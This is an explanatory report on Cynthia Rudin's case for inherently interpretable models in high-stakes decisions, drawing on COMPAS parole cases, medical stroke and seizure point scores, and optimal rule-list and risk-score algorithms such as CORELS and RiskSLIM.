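# The case for inherently interpretable models over post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions

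## What the argument claims and where it came from

Interpretable machine learning is the study of predictive models whose workings people can understand. Banks, hospitals, courts and parole boards use predictive models to estimate who will default, fall ill or offend again, and often nobody who relies on a prediction can say how the model made it. Developers can keep such a model and add an explanation of its output, or replace it with a model that people can understand. The best-known case for replacement is Rudin (2019), an article by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She argues that when a decision can do serious harm, explanations of models people can't understand are not good enough, and that understandable models can usually perform as well.

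Glenn Rodríguez's parole hearings show the problem in practice. In 2016 the New York parole board turned him down despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), the reason was a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of committing another crime. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the inputs to his score. But the maker of COMPAS treats the weights as proprietary, so he could not show how much the mistake had affected the result, and nobody corrected it. He went back to the board in 2017 with the same faulty score, argued for release anyway, and left prison that May.

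The score's influence on the board is less certain than the story suggests. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of New York parole denials and found that in 85 percent of them COMPAS had rated the prisoner a low risk for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative, but it shows that the board denies parole to many people whom the program rates as low risk. New York was still using a version of COMPAS in 2023, when Fordham Law News published a law professor's complaint about its secrecy in *Prof. Martha Rayner Says "Parole Board should not be able to outsource"*.

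An explanation of the model might have listed the answers that did most to raise Rodríguez's score, while a readable model in its place would have let him correct the wrong answer and work out the new score himself.

### The terms

In this report, a model is a formula or procedure that turns facts about a case, such as age, blood pressure or number of past arrests, into a prediction. These facts are called input features. A learning algorithm fits the model to training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. Training error is the model's error on those cases, and test error is its error on cases not used in the fitting. Only test error indicates how well the model will do in use. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) gives the example of a method that prices a house by copying the price of the most similar house in its database. Its training error is zero because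 every house in the database is most similar to itself, but that reveals very little about how well the method would price houses still on the market. A model that has learned chance details of its training data in this way is said to overfit.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends on which cases are in the sample. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) cite an example from fertility medicine in which the developers' AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases that any model would rank correctly.

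A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously harm someone, such as one about bail, diagnosis or credit. Sometimes a score almost entirely determines the decision. ProPublica reported in April 2025 that a new Louisiana law gives much of the parole board's power to a risk score that rules out early release for thousands of prisoners.

A black box is a model that people cannot understand, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that the COMPAS documentation describes a weighted sum of two age variables and several subscales, which draw on a 137-item questionnaire. This formula is long but understandable, so Rodríguez was defeated by secrecy rather than mathematical complexity.

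Designers restrict the form of an inherently interpretable model so that people can follow how it reaches each prediction. Rudin and Carlson print an example, a small decision tree for predicting arrest within two years, which a defendant can check by hand. The tree predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes and no arrest for anyone else aged 26 or over. For people under 26 with three or fewer priors, the prediction depends on the number of priors and any juvenile record.

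A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's predictions that a separate procedure produces afterwards. It comes in four main kinds:

- A stand-in model is a simpler model that imitates the black box's predictions, either everywhere or in the neighbourhood of one case.
- A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, as with the "Quantitative Input Influence" measures for a refused loan that *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) describes.
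- A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks the pixels to which the model's output responds.
- A counterfactual names a change in the inputs that would have reversed the outcome, such as a smaller debt that would have turned a refused loan into a granted one.

### From DARPA's programme to Rudin's reply

Interest in explanation grew out of the success of models that nobody could understand. On 10 August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a four-year programme to begin in May 2017. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) describes how early AI systems applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but were expensive to build and failed outside narrow conditions. It adds that the learning methods that replaced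 them worked better but offered less explanation of their results. DARPA wanted tools for the people who use these results, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to act on a program's recommendation.

The call set out three strategies: modifying deep neural networks so that their internal features were easier to explain, developing methods that learn interpretable models from the start, and probing any finished model from outside to infer an approximate, explainable version of it. DARPA was therefore prepared to fund both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, and one of its examples of an interpretable model was a type of rule list that Rudin had co-invented. Rudin objected to DARPA's premise that accuracy and explainability are in "inherent tension". DARPA illustrated this premise with a chart and recommended interpretable models "even if their performance is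 less than optimal".

Many researchers assumed that accurate prediction required a black box. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public contest in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting loan default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues complained in their 2021 survey that most of the literature on explanation never addresses whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

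Rudin's reply first appeared as *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a paper for a workshop on "critiquing and correcting trends" at NeurIPS 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The journal version, ten pages in the May 2019 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, removed "please" from the title and added a call to use interpretable models instead. In July 2021 Rudin and five co-authors published the survey, which restates the position as a set of principles and adds ten technical challenges. Some are old problems, such as finding the best small decision tree or point score. Others are much harder, such as separating the concepts inside a neural network or making reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) interpretable.

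Others took up the argument in their own fields. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* (2024) repeats the claim that the superior accuracy of black boxes is a myth. It adds that vendors have a commercial motive to sell explanations, because they have invested heavily in black boxes and interpretable models are hard to build.

### Premises and conclusion

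The 2019 argument has five premises.

1. Accurate prediction does not, in general, require a black box.
2. Post-hoc explanations are not faithful: they do not match what the black box computes.
3. Explanations often omit so much that the model's working stays obscure.
4. A black box combines badly with information that was not in its data.
5. A black box with an explanation attached complicates the decision procedure and invites human error.

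Therefore, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should build inherently interpretable models and stop explaining black boxes.

Premise 1 is empirical, and the words "in general" are important. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues claim that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One data set on which a black box wins would not refute that, and ten on which it does not win would not guarantee a good readable model for the eleventh. Rudin writes in her 2019 article that she has worked on many high-stakes applications and has yet to find one that needs a full black box. This is expert testimony and has some value as evidence, but it is not a survey of the field. Rudin and colleagues also acknowledge an exception in the 2021 survey, which is that accuracy almost always suffers when a model becomes extremely small.

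The premise also covers two claims that need different evidence. The first is about accuracy on a fixed data set with a fixed measure of error, which anyone can test by running both kinds of model and comparing them. The second is about the whole process of building a model, in which people look at a result, notice a problem with the data, fix it and start again. Rudin contends that a readable model makes such problems easier to notice and so ends up more accurate, which no comparison on a fixed data set can test.

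The conceptual core of Premise 2 concerns explanations that are themselves models, built to predict what the black box will predict. If such a model agreed with the black box on every possible case, it could replace the black box. So if both are still needed, they must disagree somewhere. Rudin (2021) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a slide lecture that shares the article's title, that an explanation right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. How often a given explanation is wrong, and whether it is wrong where it matters, are empirical questions that this argument does not settle. The argument also does not apply to every kind of explanation. A counterfactual is a claim about a single case, and the lender can check it exactly by running the model again with the smaller debt.

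Two models can make nearly the same predictions from different inputs. Rudin's usual example is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a simple approximation to COMPAS scores, found that race had a significant weight in it, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that the approximation was wrong about age, which COMPAS seems to treat non-linearly, and that after a correction for age the scores did not necessarily depend on race. They also said that they could not verify their own reconstruction, since only the maker has the formula. The example shows that an approximation can mislead people about which inputs matter, but it does not settle how COMPAS works.

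The claim in premise 3 that explanations omit things is nearly true by definition, because an explanation that left nothing out would be the model itself. But evidence is needed to determine whether they omit what a person needs. Rudin gives the example of a borrower who is refused a loan. Two counterfactuals are true: she would have gotten the loan with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings, or with a job that paid $500 more a week. She needs the one that is easiest for her, and the lender doesn't know which that is.

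Premise 4 is mostly conceptual. Suppose a parole board learns that a prisoner has just finished a training course. To adjust his risk score sensibly, the members have to know whether the score already includes the course. Otherwise they might count it twice or not at all. With a readable model, they can see at a glance whether it is included. Rudin makes the same point in her slides about doctors, who can correct a simple seizure score using what they know about the patient. Whether doctors or judges make such corrections well is a separate factual question.

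Premise 5 is empirical, and Rudin supports it with arithmetic. If a clerk enters 137 items by hand and gets each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error on the form is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. The 1% rate is illustrative, the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and many errors would barely change the score. The argument also counts against long questionnaires as much as against black boxes, because a public formula with 137 inputs would have just as many typing errors, although the person it scored could at least trace their effect. Rudin, Wang and Coker mention a transparent scoring system in which a wrong input contributed to the release of a man who then committed a murder while on bail.

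Premises 2 to 5 describe disadvantages of the explained black box, and under premise 1 it has no benefit to offset them. So the conclusion is only as strong as premise 1 in the domain at hand. Where a black box predicts better, the other four premises still count, but someone has to weigh them against the interpretable model's extra errors. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) reports the opposing view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's own suggestion for regulators would bar a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

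### Where the argument stops

Rudin limits the argument to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, which means finding out why a model goes wrong. Rudin and colleagues list cases where interpretability is probably unnecessary: advertising, where little is at stake; a fully reliable model whose explanation would be trivial, such as "there is no lesion in this mammogram"; and tasks where a person can check the output afterwards, such as tracing the chambers of the heart on a scan. Self-driving cars need interpretability even if they are very reliable, because after a crash somebody will need to know the reason.

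The 2019 article makes a milder claim about troubleshooting than its title suggests. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicates the type of machine, not disease. Rudin writes that either an interpretable model or a black box with an explanation would have exposed this.

Interpretability is also a matter of degree. Rudin's slides describe a spectrum, and the survey distinguishes models whose whole calculation a person can follow from those a person can follow only in part. It prefers the former for most tabular data (data in rows and columns, where each column already means something, such as age or blood pressure). The criteria for interpretability depend on the domain. For a table of patient records, they usually include using few inputs. Using only six pixels would not make an image classifier interpretable,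 so for photographs Rudin looks instead for networks that compare parts of a picture with known examples. An interpretable model gives people enough information to decide whether to trust it, and they may decide not to.

This flexibility is the weakest point in the set-up. *No silver bullet* (2023) objects that no rigorous definition of an interpretable model exists and that a widely accepted one is unlikely. Rudin and colleagues reply that predictive performance has no single definition either, and people choose the measure that suits the problem. That is a fair reply, but only up to a point. The slides define a model as interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is "useful to someone" or respects some known structure of the domain, and such a wide definition makes it much easier to find an interpretable model that matches the black box. Any test of premise 1 therefore has to fix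 what counts as interpretable before it compares the errors.

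## Point scores in medicine as a precedent

Doctors were making high-stakes decisions with models that fit on a card long before the debate over black boxes. A point score, or scoring system, assigns a small whole number to each of a few findings. The doctor adds up the numbers and uses a table to convert the total into a risk. Rudin writes that physicians have developed hundreds of these scores, so doctors have already tried much of what she recommends. She traces the form back to a 1928 parole model that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

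In 1953 Virginia Apgar, an anaesthetist at Columbia University, proposed a score for newborn babies. One minute after birth, someone in the delivery room rates the baby's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour 0, 1 or 2 each, for a total between 0 and 10. Apgar chose the signs and points from clinical experience, without statistical fitting, and then compared the totals with how the babies fared. Hospitals still use her score.

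William Knaus and colleagues published a larger score for intensive care, the first version of APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), in 1981. The 1985 version, APACHE II, gives points for twelve routine measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, and for age and chronic illness. The maximum is 71, and an equation uses the total and the reason for admission to estimate the patient's probability of dying in hospital. Later versions took their weights from regression and grew to more than a hundred terms, so doctors need software to calculate them. Hospitals use APACHE mostly to compare death rates between units, and less often to decide how to treat one patient.

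### How doctors build a score

The stroke scores are a better example of a model used to decide treatment. In atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. Anticoagulants such as warfarin slow clotting and prevent many of the resulting strokes, but they can cause dangerous bleeding. The doctor has to decide whether a patient's risk of stroke is high enough to justify the drug.

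Gage, Waterman and colleagues (2001), in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke*, built the CHADS2 score by merging two older schemes. They chose the points themselves, then tested the score on the records of 1,733 Medicare patients who had left hospital without warfarin, 94 of whom were later readmitted with a stroke. The score's c statistic, which for a yes-no outcome is the same as the AUC, was 0.82, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for the older schemes.

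Other developers base the points on regression coefficients. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the GLORIA-AF Stroke Weighted Risk Score*, started with 17 yes-or-no risk factors in 20,517 patients and kept the ten that a regression selected most consistently. They scaled the ten coefficients to whole numbers from 1 to 5. An earlier clot or stroke (0.858) got 5 points. Diabetes (0.194) got 2, but heart failure (0.183) got 1, the same as high cholesterol (0.088).

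Rudin warns that rounding regression coefficients tends to lose accuracy, but in this case the c statistic fell only from 0.669 for the full regression to 0.661 for the rounded score, a difference well within chance. It fell to 0.643 when Xie and colleagues gave all ten factors one point each. Algorithms such as the one behind the 2HELPS2B seizure score avoid the loss from rounding by searching for good whole numbers directly.

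### One patient, from findings to treatment

A 78-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure and diabetes, but has never had heart failure, a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief attack that resembles a stroke).

| CHADS2 finding | Points if present | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 | 0 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or older | 1 | 1 |
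| Diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 |

Gage and colleagues estimated that untreated patients with a score of 0 have 1.9 strokes per 100 patients a year. The rate rises to 2.8, 4.0, 5.9, 8.5, 12.5 and 18.2 for scores of 1 to 6. This man scores 3, so his yearly risk is about 5.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 7.3%.

UC San Diego Health's *Stroke Risk Assessment (CHADS2, CHA2DS2-VASc)* recommends an anticoagulant at a score of 2 or more, along with an assessment of bleeding risk. According to ESC (2024), the European Society of Cardiology's atrial fibrillation guideline, warfarin and similar drugs cut stroke risk by 64% in trials. If that holds for this man, treatment would lower his yearly risk from 5.9% to about 2.1%, and treating 100 men like him for a year would prevent about four strokes. The doctor weighs that benefit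 against the risk that the drug causes bleeding.

Suppose the diabetes entry belongs in another patient's file. The doctor subtracts a point, reads off a risk of 4.0%, and sees that the recommendation stays the same. If the file had instead left out an old stroke, the correct total would be 5 and the risk 12.5%. Glenn Rodríguez could not check his COMPAS score this way.

### Why crude weights work

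CHADS2 counts an earlier stroke for exactly twice as much as diabetes, which looks arbitrary. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) explains why such crude weights do so little harm. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict how the faculty would later rate 111 graduate students. Predictions using regression weights correlated 0.38 with the ratings of students outside the fitting sample, while predictions using equal weights correlated 0.48. The admissions committee's judgement correlated only 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 of the students.

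Dawes drew on 25 years of research that followed Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. He found no study in which experts beat a statistical formula when both used the same coded information. His explanation is that people are good at choosing what information to look for but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity of each case. Their severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

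Equal weights work best when each factor shifts the risk in the same direction whatever the values of the others, as one would expect of the five CHADS2 factors. They also do well when data are scarce, because regression weights then pick up chance patterns. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before its weights beat equal ones on new cases. He compared equal weights with unaided judgement and with regression on small samples, so his result does not show that they would match a model fitted to a very large data set. In the 20,517 patients of the 2026 stroke study, the weighted score beat the equal-weight version by a small but statistically significant margin.

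### How well the scores predict

Researchers judge a risk score by its discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients by risk, which the c statistic measures. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match observed rates.

CHADS2 discriminated much less well when other researchers tested it elsewhere. In *Refining clinical risk stratification for predicting stroke*, Lip, Nieuwlaat and colleagues (2010) followed 1,084 European patients who were not on anticoagulants at the start and found a c statistic between 0.56 and 0.60, depending on how they grouped the totals. They also introduced its successor, CHA2DS2-VASc, which gives 2 points for age 75 or older and adds a point each for age 65 to 74, vascular disease and female sex. The new score had a c statistic of 0.606, but because the sample had only 25 strokes and other clots, the confidence interval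 ran from 0.513, barely better than chance, to 0.699.

Larger studies have since narrowed the range without raising it much. Xie and colleagues tested the scores on 8,309 patients in European and Asia-Pacific registries and found AUCs of 0.612 for CHA2DS2-VASc and 0.652 for their new score. Most patients in modern registries take anticoagulants, which prevent many of the strokes that the score predicts. This could explain some of the score's weakness, but probably not most of it. In *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA*, Lam, Romiti and colleagues (2025) found an AUC for ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked vessel) of 0.660 among 3,747 patients without anticoagulants, against 0.638 in the whole registry. Gregory Lip, who helped to design CHA2DS2-VASc, co-wrote both studies, so neither is a fully independent test.

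CHA2DS2-VASc was meant to identify the few patients who can safely go without a drug, a more modest aim than ranking everybody. Lip and colleagues called patients with a score of 0 "truly low risk" because none of the 103 had a clot or stroke within a year. But with so few patients, that result is still consistent with a true yearly rate of almost 3%. According to the ESC, the treatment threshold for most scores is between 0.6% and 1.0%.

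Calibration matters at least as much here, because the decision depends on the absolute risk. Gage's table predicts at least 5.9 strokes a year per 100 patients with a CHADS2 score of 3 or more. In the European sample, 3.2% of such patients had a stroke or other clot. That figure is based on six events, and many of the patients took aspirin or a similar drug, but it suggests that the 5.9% for the man in the example may be too high today. The scores can also predict too few strokes. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Predictive Performance*, a 2025 review of studies in kidney patients, found that among people on dialysis, CHADS2 did so at every score and CHA2DS2-VASc only at scores of 0 and 1.

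The ESC calls the predictive value of the stroke scores "generally modest" and says there is little trial evidence that using them improves care. It still recommends using a simple score and also considering factors the scores leave out, such as cancer and kidney disease.

### Whether visible flaws get corrected

One argument for readable models is that people can see and fix their flaws. The sex point in CHA2DS2-VASc is a good test of this argument because the point and much of the evidence for it were visible from the start. In the 2010 sample, 16 of 442 women and 9 of 642 men had a stroke or other clot. After adjustment for other factors, the odds for women were about 2.5 times those for men, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.9. Lip and colleagues also cited earlier cohorts in which women had a higher risk.

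The point for female sex could decide treatment. A 60-year-old woman whose only other risk factor is high blood pressure scores 2, and a man with the same history scores 1. If the rule is to treat at 2 or more, she gets the drug and he does not. Some guideline writers therefore set a higher threshold for women, which cancelled out the point. In 2024, fourteen years after the score appeared, the ESC proposed using it without the point, under the name CHA2DS2-VA. It argued that female sex modifies the effect of age and is not a risk factor in itself, that the point complicates practice, and that it leaves out non-binary and transgender people.

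The change has also been easy to dispute, because everyone can see which point was removed. A critique in *European Cardiology Review*, *2024 ESC Atrial Fibrillation Guidelines* (2025), objects that the decision rests on the guideline writers' belief that the point complicates practice. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* (2025) notes that the point was included partly because doctors were undertreating women. Lam and colleagues found that the score predicts about equally well with the point (an AUC of 0.632 for strokes and other clots) and without it (0.637). They also found that, among patients without anticoagulants, women had 1.86 times the men's risk of ischaemic stroke, though the lower bound of the confidence interval was 1.03. Removing the point may be harmless, or it may mean that fewer women get a drug they need.

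Race terms lasted longer in medical scores. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones, collected examples. One heart-failure score adds three points for any patient who is not Black, so Black patients appear to be at lower risk of dying and may get less care. Another example was the standard formulas for estimating kidney function from a blood test, which from 1999 multiplied the result by roughly 1.2 for Black patients. The formulas did this because Black participants in the underlying studies had different blood values at the same measured kidney function. Critics argued that race is a poor stand-in for whatever causes that difference.

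The multiplier delayed some Black patients' progress towards a kidney transplant. In the United States, adults start to collect waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. With the 2009 multiplier of 1.159, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 got 20.9 and had to wait until the disease was worse. In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race, and in 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. The new formula also has errors, tending to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black patients and to overestimate it in others.

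Anyone who read the kidney formula could see its race term, yet the term remained from 1999 to 2021. Apgar wrote in 1953 that colour was the least satisfactory of her five signs, and delivery rooms still score it. Seeing a flaw was evidently not enough to remove it; somebody also had to collect better data and persuade the bodies that set the standard. Some flaws also cannot be found by reading the score. For example, a doctor could not tell from the CHADS2 card that it predicts too few strokes in dialysis patients. Researchers discovered this only by following such patients and counting their strokes.

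The choice between stroke scores also indicates what doctors valued in them. In the 2010 comparison, a score from the Framingham heart study had the highest c statistic, 0.638. Lip and colleagues noted that it relied on a complicated formula and that guidelines had not adopted it. Its lead over CHA2DS2-VASc could easily have been due to chance, and it placed almost half the patients in the low-risk group, so guideline writers had reasons besides its complexity to pass it over. The success of the simpler scores is good evidence that doctors will use a model they can work out by hand and will argue about its terms, but weak evidence that such a model is as accurate as the data allow, because nobody selected these scores by searching for the most accurate one.

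## How an algorithm finds a small, accurate model

Algorithms find the models that Rudin recommends by searching through data, although these models often look like rules of thumb. The doctors who built the stroke scores chose the points themselves or rounded the results of a regression. The methods described here instead define what makes a small model best, then search for the model that meets that definition.

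This search is harder than training most black boxes. Training a neural network adjusts each of its many parameters slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Small adjustments like these aren't possible here, because a rule is either in a list or out of it, and a whole-number score can't change by a fraction of a point. The algorithm has to compare separate candidate models instead, and there can be billions of them.

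### The objective

Rudin sets out one objective that most of these methods share in some form. The algorithm looks for the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

training error + λ × size of the model

The error is the share of cases the model gets wrong, and the size is the number of its parts, such as the rules in a list or the leaves (end points) of a tree. The user sets λ (lambda), the penalty for each part, before the search starts.

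Suppose λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases. Each extra rule adds as much to the sum as 10 more errors, so it must remove at least 10 errors to be worth adding. A list with three rules and 340 errors has a sum of 0.340 + 0.030 = 0.370. Adding a fourth rule that cuts the errors to 332 raises the sum to 0.372, so the shorter list is better. If the fourth rule cuts the errors to 325 instead, the sum falls to 0.365 and the longer list is better.

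There is no correct value for the penalty λ. Setting it low gives long lists that may overfit, while setting it high leaves out rules that would have helped. Rudin and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation (repeatedly fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest) or by asking users how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter model.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first statement that applies. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds a rule list and proves that no other list has a lower value of the objective.

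CORELS only accepts yes-or-no inputs, so someone first has to divide age into bands and prior offences into ranges. A separate step then collects candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Because the order of the rules matters, 100 candidates can form more than nine billion lists of up to five rules.

CORELS starts with an empty list and builds longer ones by adding one candidate at a time to the end. For each list, it sets every rule's prediction to the more common outcome among the cases that reach the rule and fit its condition. A final "otherwise" rule covers the remaining cases.

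CORELS avoids checking most of the nine billion lists because mistakes near the top of a list are permanent. Once an early rule has covered a person, no later rule can change that person's prediction. A longer list therefore can't score lower than the errors of its first few rules plus the penalty for those rules. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.370, again with 1,000 cases and λ at 0.01. If two opening rules already make 350 errors on the people they cover, every list that begins with them scores at least 0.350 + 0.020 = 0.370, so CORELS can discard them all without checking any. If the two rules make 345 errors, the minimum is 0.365 and the two-rule list could still be the best. But a third rule would raise the minimum to 0.375, so CORELS discards all the longer lists.

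Angelino and colleagues prove several other bounds of this kind:

- An optimal list can't have more rules than the best score so far divided by λ, which is 37 here.
- Each rule in an optimal list must cover at least a share λ of the cases (10 of the 1,000), because a rule that covers fewer cannot remove enough errors to pay its price.
- If some people have identical recorded facts but different outcomes, any model must get some of them wrong. CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to the minimum.
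- The same rules in a different order cover the same people overall, so CORELS keeps only the best order. Five rules have 120 orders, and without this saving the program could not solve most problems of reasonable size.

The search ends when CORELS has scored or discarded every list, which proves that the best one it found is optimal. In tests with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

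The proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the candidates that the user supplied. If the user chose poor age bands, CORELS finds the best list that uses those bands. On new cases, its lists were about as accurate as those of standard tree-building programs, or better.

Rudin's 2019 article prints a list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. It predicts whether police will arrest someone within two years:

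1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same county's data and short enough to criticise. It predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three priors but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, because the first rule covers only men and the second starts at age 21. Probably too few women under 21 have such records for a rule about them to reduce errors enough to offset the penalty for adding it.

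Angelino and colleagues warn that the lists can be used only for prediction, not for setting policy, because they do not describe causes or account for some mistakes being worse than others. The objective penalizes a wrong prediction of arrest and a missed arrest equally, though a court may consider one worse than the other.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Since the 1980s, the usual way to build one has been greedy. CART, a program from 1984, picks the question that best separates the outcomes, splits the cases by their answers, and repeats the process in each group. It then prunes branches that add little, but it never goes back to replace an early question that turned out to be a poor choice.

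Greedy search can fail when two facts matter only in combination. Suppose a drug harms patients who have exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other. Neither variant alone predicts harm, since half the patients with it are harmed and so are half of those without it. A greedy program therefore has no basis for testing either one, although a tree that tests both would be right every time.

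GOSDT, a program that Rudin's group published in 2020, instead searches for the best whole tree, with a penalty of λ for each leaf. Rudin and colleagues compare it with CART on Monk 2, an old artificial test problem. CART's tree has 16 leaves and gets 69.4% of new cases right, while GOSDT's has 9 leaves and gets 73.2% right. Neither result is impressive, because always answering "no" would get 67% right. The true rule in Monk 2 is that exactly two of six conditions hold, which a small tree cannot express.

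The proof of optimality is useful even when the optimal tree predicts badly, because it shows that the cause is the limit on the tree's size. The analyst should then allow a larger tree or try another kind of model. If a greedy tree predicts badly, the analyst can't tell whether the cause is the size limit or the greedy method.

### Point scores

RiskSLIM is the corresponding program for point scores. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, define the best score as the one that minimises this sum:

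(1/n) × Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × sᵢ)) + λ × number of findings with non-zero points

Here n is the number of training cases, and sᵢ is the total for case i, including a constant. The label yᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. In the 2019 version, the points for each finding must be whole numbers from −10 to 10.

The first part of the sum is the logistic loss, which ordinary logistic regression also uses. It is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened. If police rearrest someone whose predicted risk was 73.1%, that case adds 0.31 to the total before averaging. If the predicted risk was 26.9%, it adds 1.31. The logistic loss suits a score that has to produce probabilities, but λ no longer translates simply into a number of errors.

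The easy alternative is to round the coefficients of a regression, but this can go wrong. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with coefficients of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and many more small numbers. Rounding gives 5, 6 and a row of zeros, which removes the combined contribution of the small terms. The GLORIA-AF stroke score avoided this problem because its developers scaled up the coefficients before rounding, and the largest was only about ten times the smallest.

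RiskSLIM searches directly over whole-number points. Computing the loss of one candidate score requires going through every training case, so the program works mostly with an underestimate that is quicker to compute. The loss is a bowl-shaped function of the points, so a plane that touches it from below at one place never rises above it anywhere else. RiskSLIM collects such planes and uses the highest one at each place as its estimate of the loss. It divides the possible scores into regions and discards any region where even the underestimate is worse than the loss of the best score found so far. When no regions are left, it has proved that its best score is optimal.

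Users can also add their own requirements, such as a limit on the number of findings, and see how much each one reduces performance. Ustun and Rudin point out that if a provably optimal score still performs badly, the requirements were too strict.

Rudin's article gives a RiskSLIM score for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. The table applies the score to a 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for breaking a local ordinance.

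| Finding | Points if true | This person |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 | 0 |
| Prior arrest for a local ordinance offence | 1 | 0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 |

The risk is 1/(1 + exp(1 − score)), so a score of 2 gives a risk of 73.1%. The other possible scores, −1, 0, 1, 3 and 4, give risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 88.1% and 95.3%. Each additional point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

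The table shows how much the age bands matter. If the same person left prison at 25, the score would be 1 and the predicted risk 50%. A person's real risk doesn't drop by 23 percentage points on a birthday. The model has this abrupt step because it uses so few points, and a judge who can see the step can allow for it.

FasterRisk, which Jiachang Liu, Rudin and colleagues published in 2022, is faster than RiskSLIM but doesn't prove that its models are optimal. It first looks for good models with few findings and decimal coefficients. Then it swaps findings in and out to collect other models that are nearly as good. It multiplies each model's coefficients by various factors, then rounds them one at a time in a way that keeps the loss low. The program finishes within minutes and doesn't need the commercial optimisation software that RiskSLIM needs for its best speed. It also returns many scores,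 so a doctor can reject one that leaves out an obvious finding and choose another.

### A learned score in intensive care

The best-known RiskSLIM score in clinical use is 2HELPS2B, which predicts seizures in critically ill patients. Many of these seizures cause no visible convulsions, so finding them takes continuous EEG monitoring (recording the brain's electrical activity), which is expensive and in short supply. The score helps doctors decide who needs monitoring most.

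Aaron Struck and colleagues, including Ustun and Rudin, published the score in *JAMA Neurology* in 2017. They used 5,427 monitoring sessions from 4,772 patients. The score gives one point for earlier seizures, one point for each of four EEG patterns, and two points for a fifth pattern, brief bursts of rhythmic discharges. The predicted risk of a seizure is 5% for a total of 0 points, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3, 73% for 4, 88% for 5, and over 95% for 6 or 7. The AUC was 0.819, and the predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 2.7 percentage points on average.

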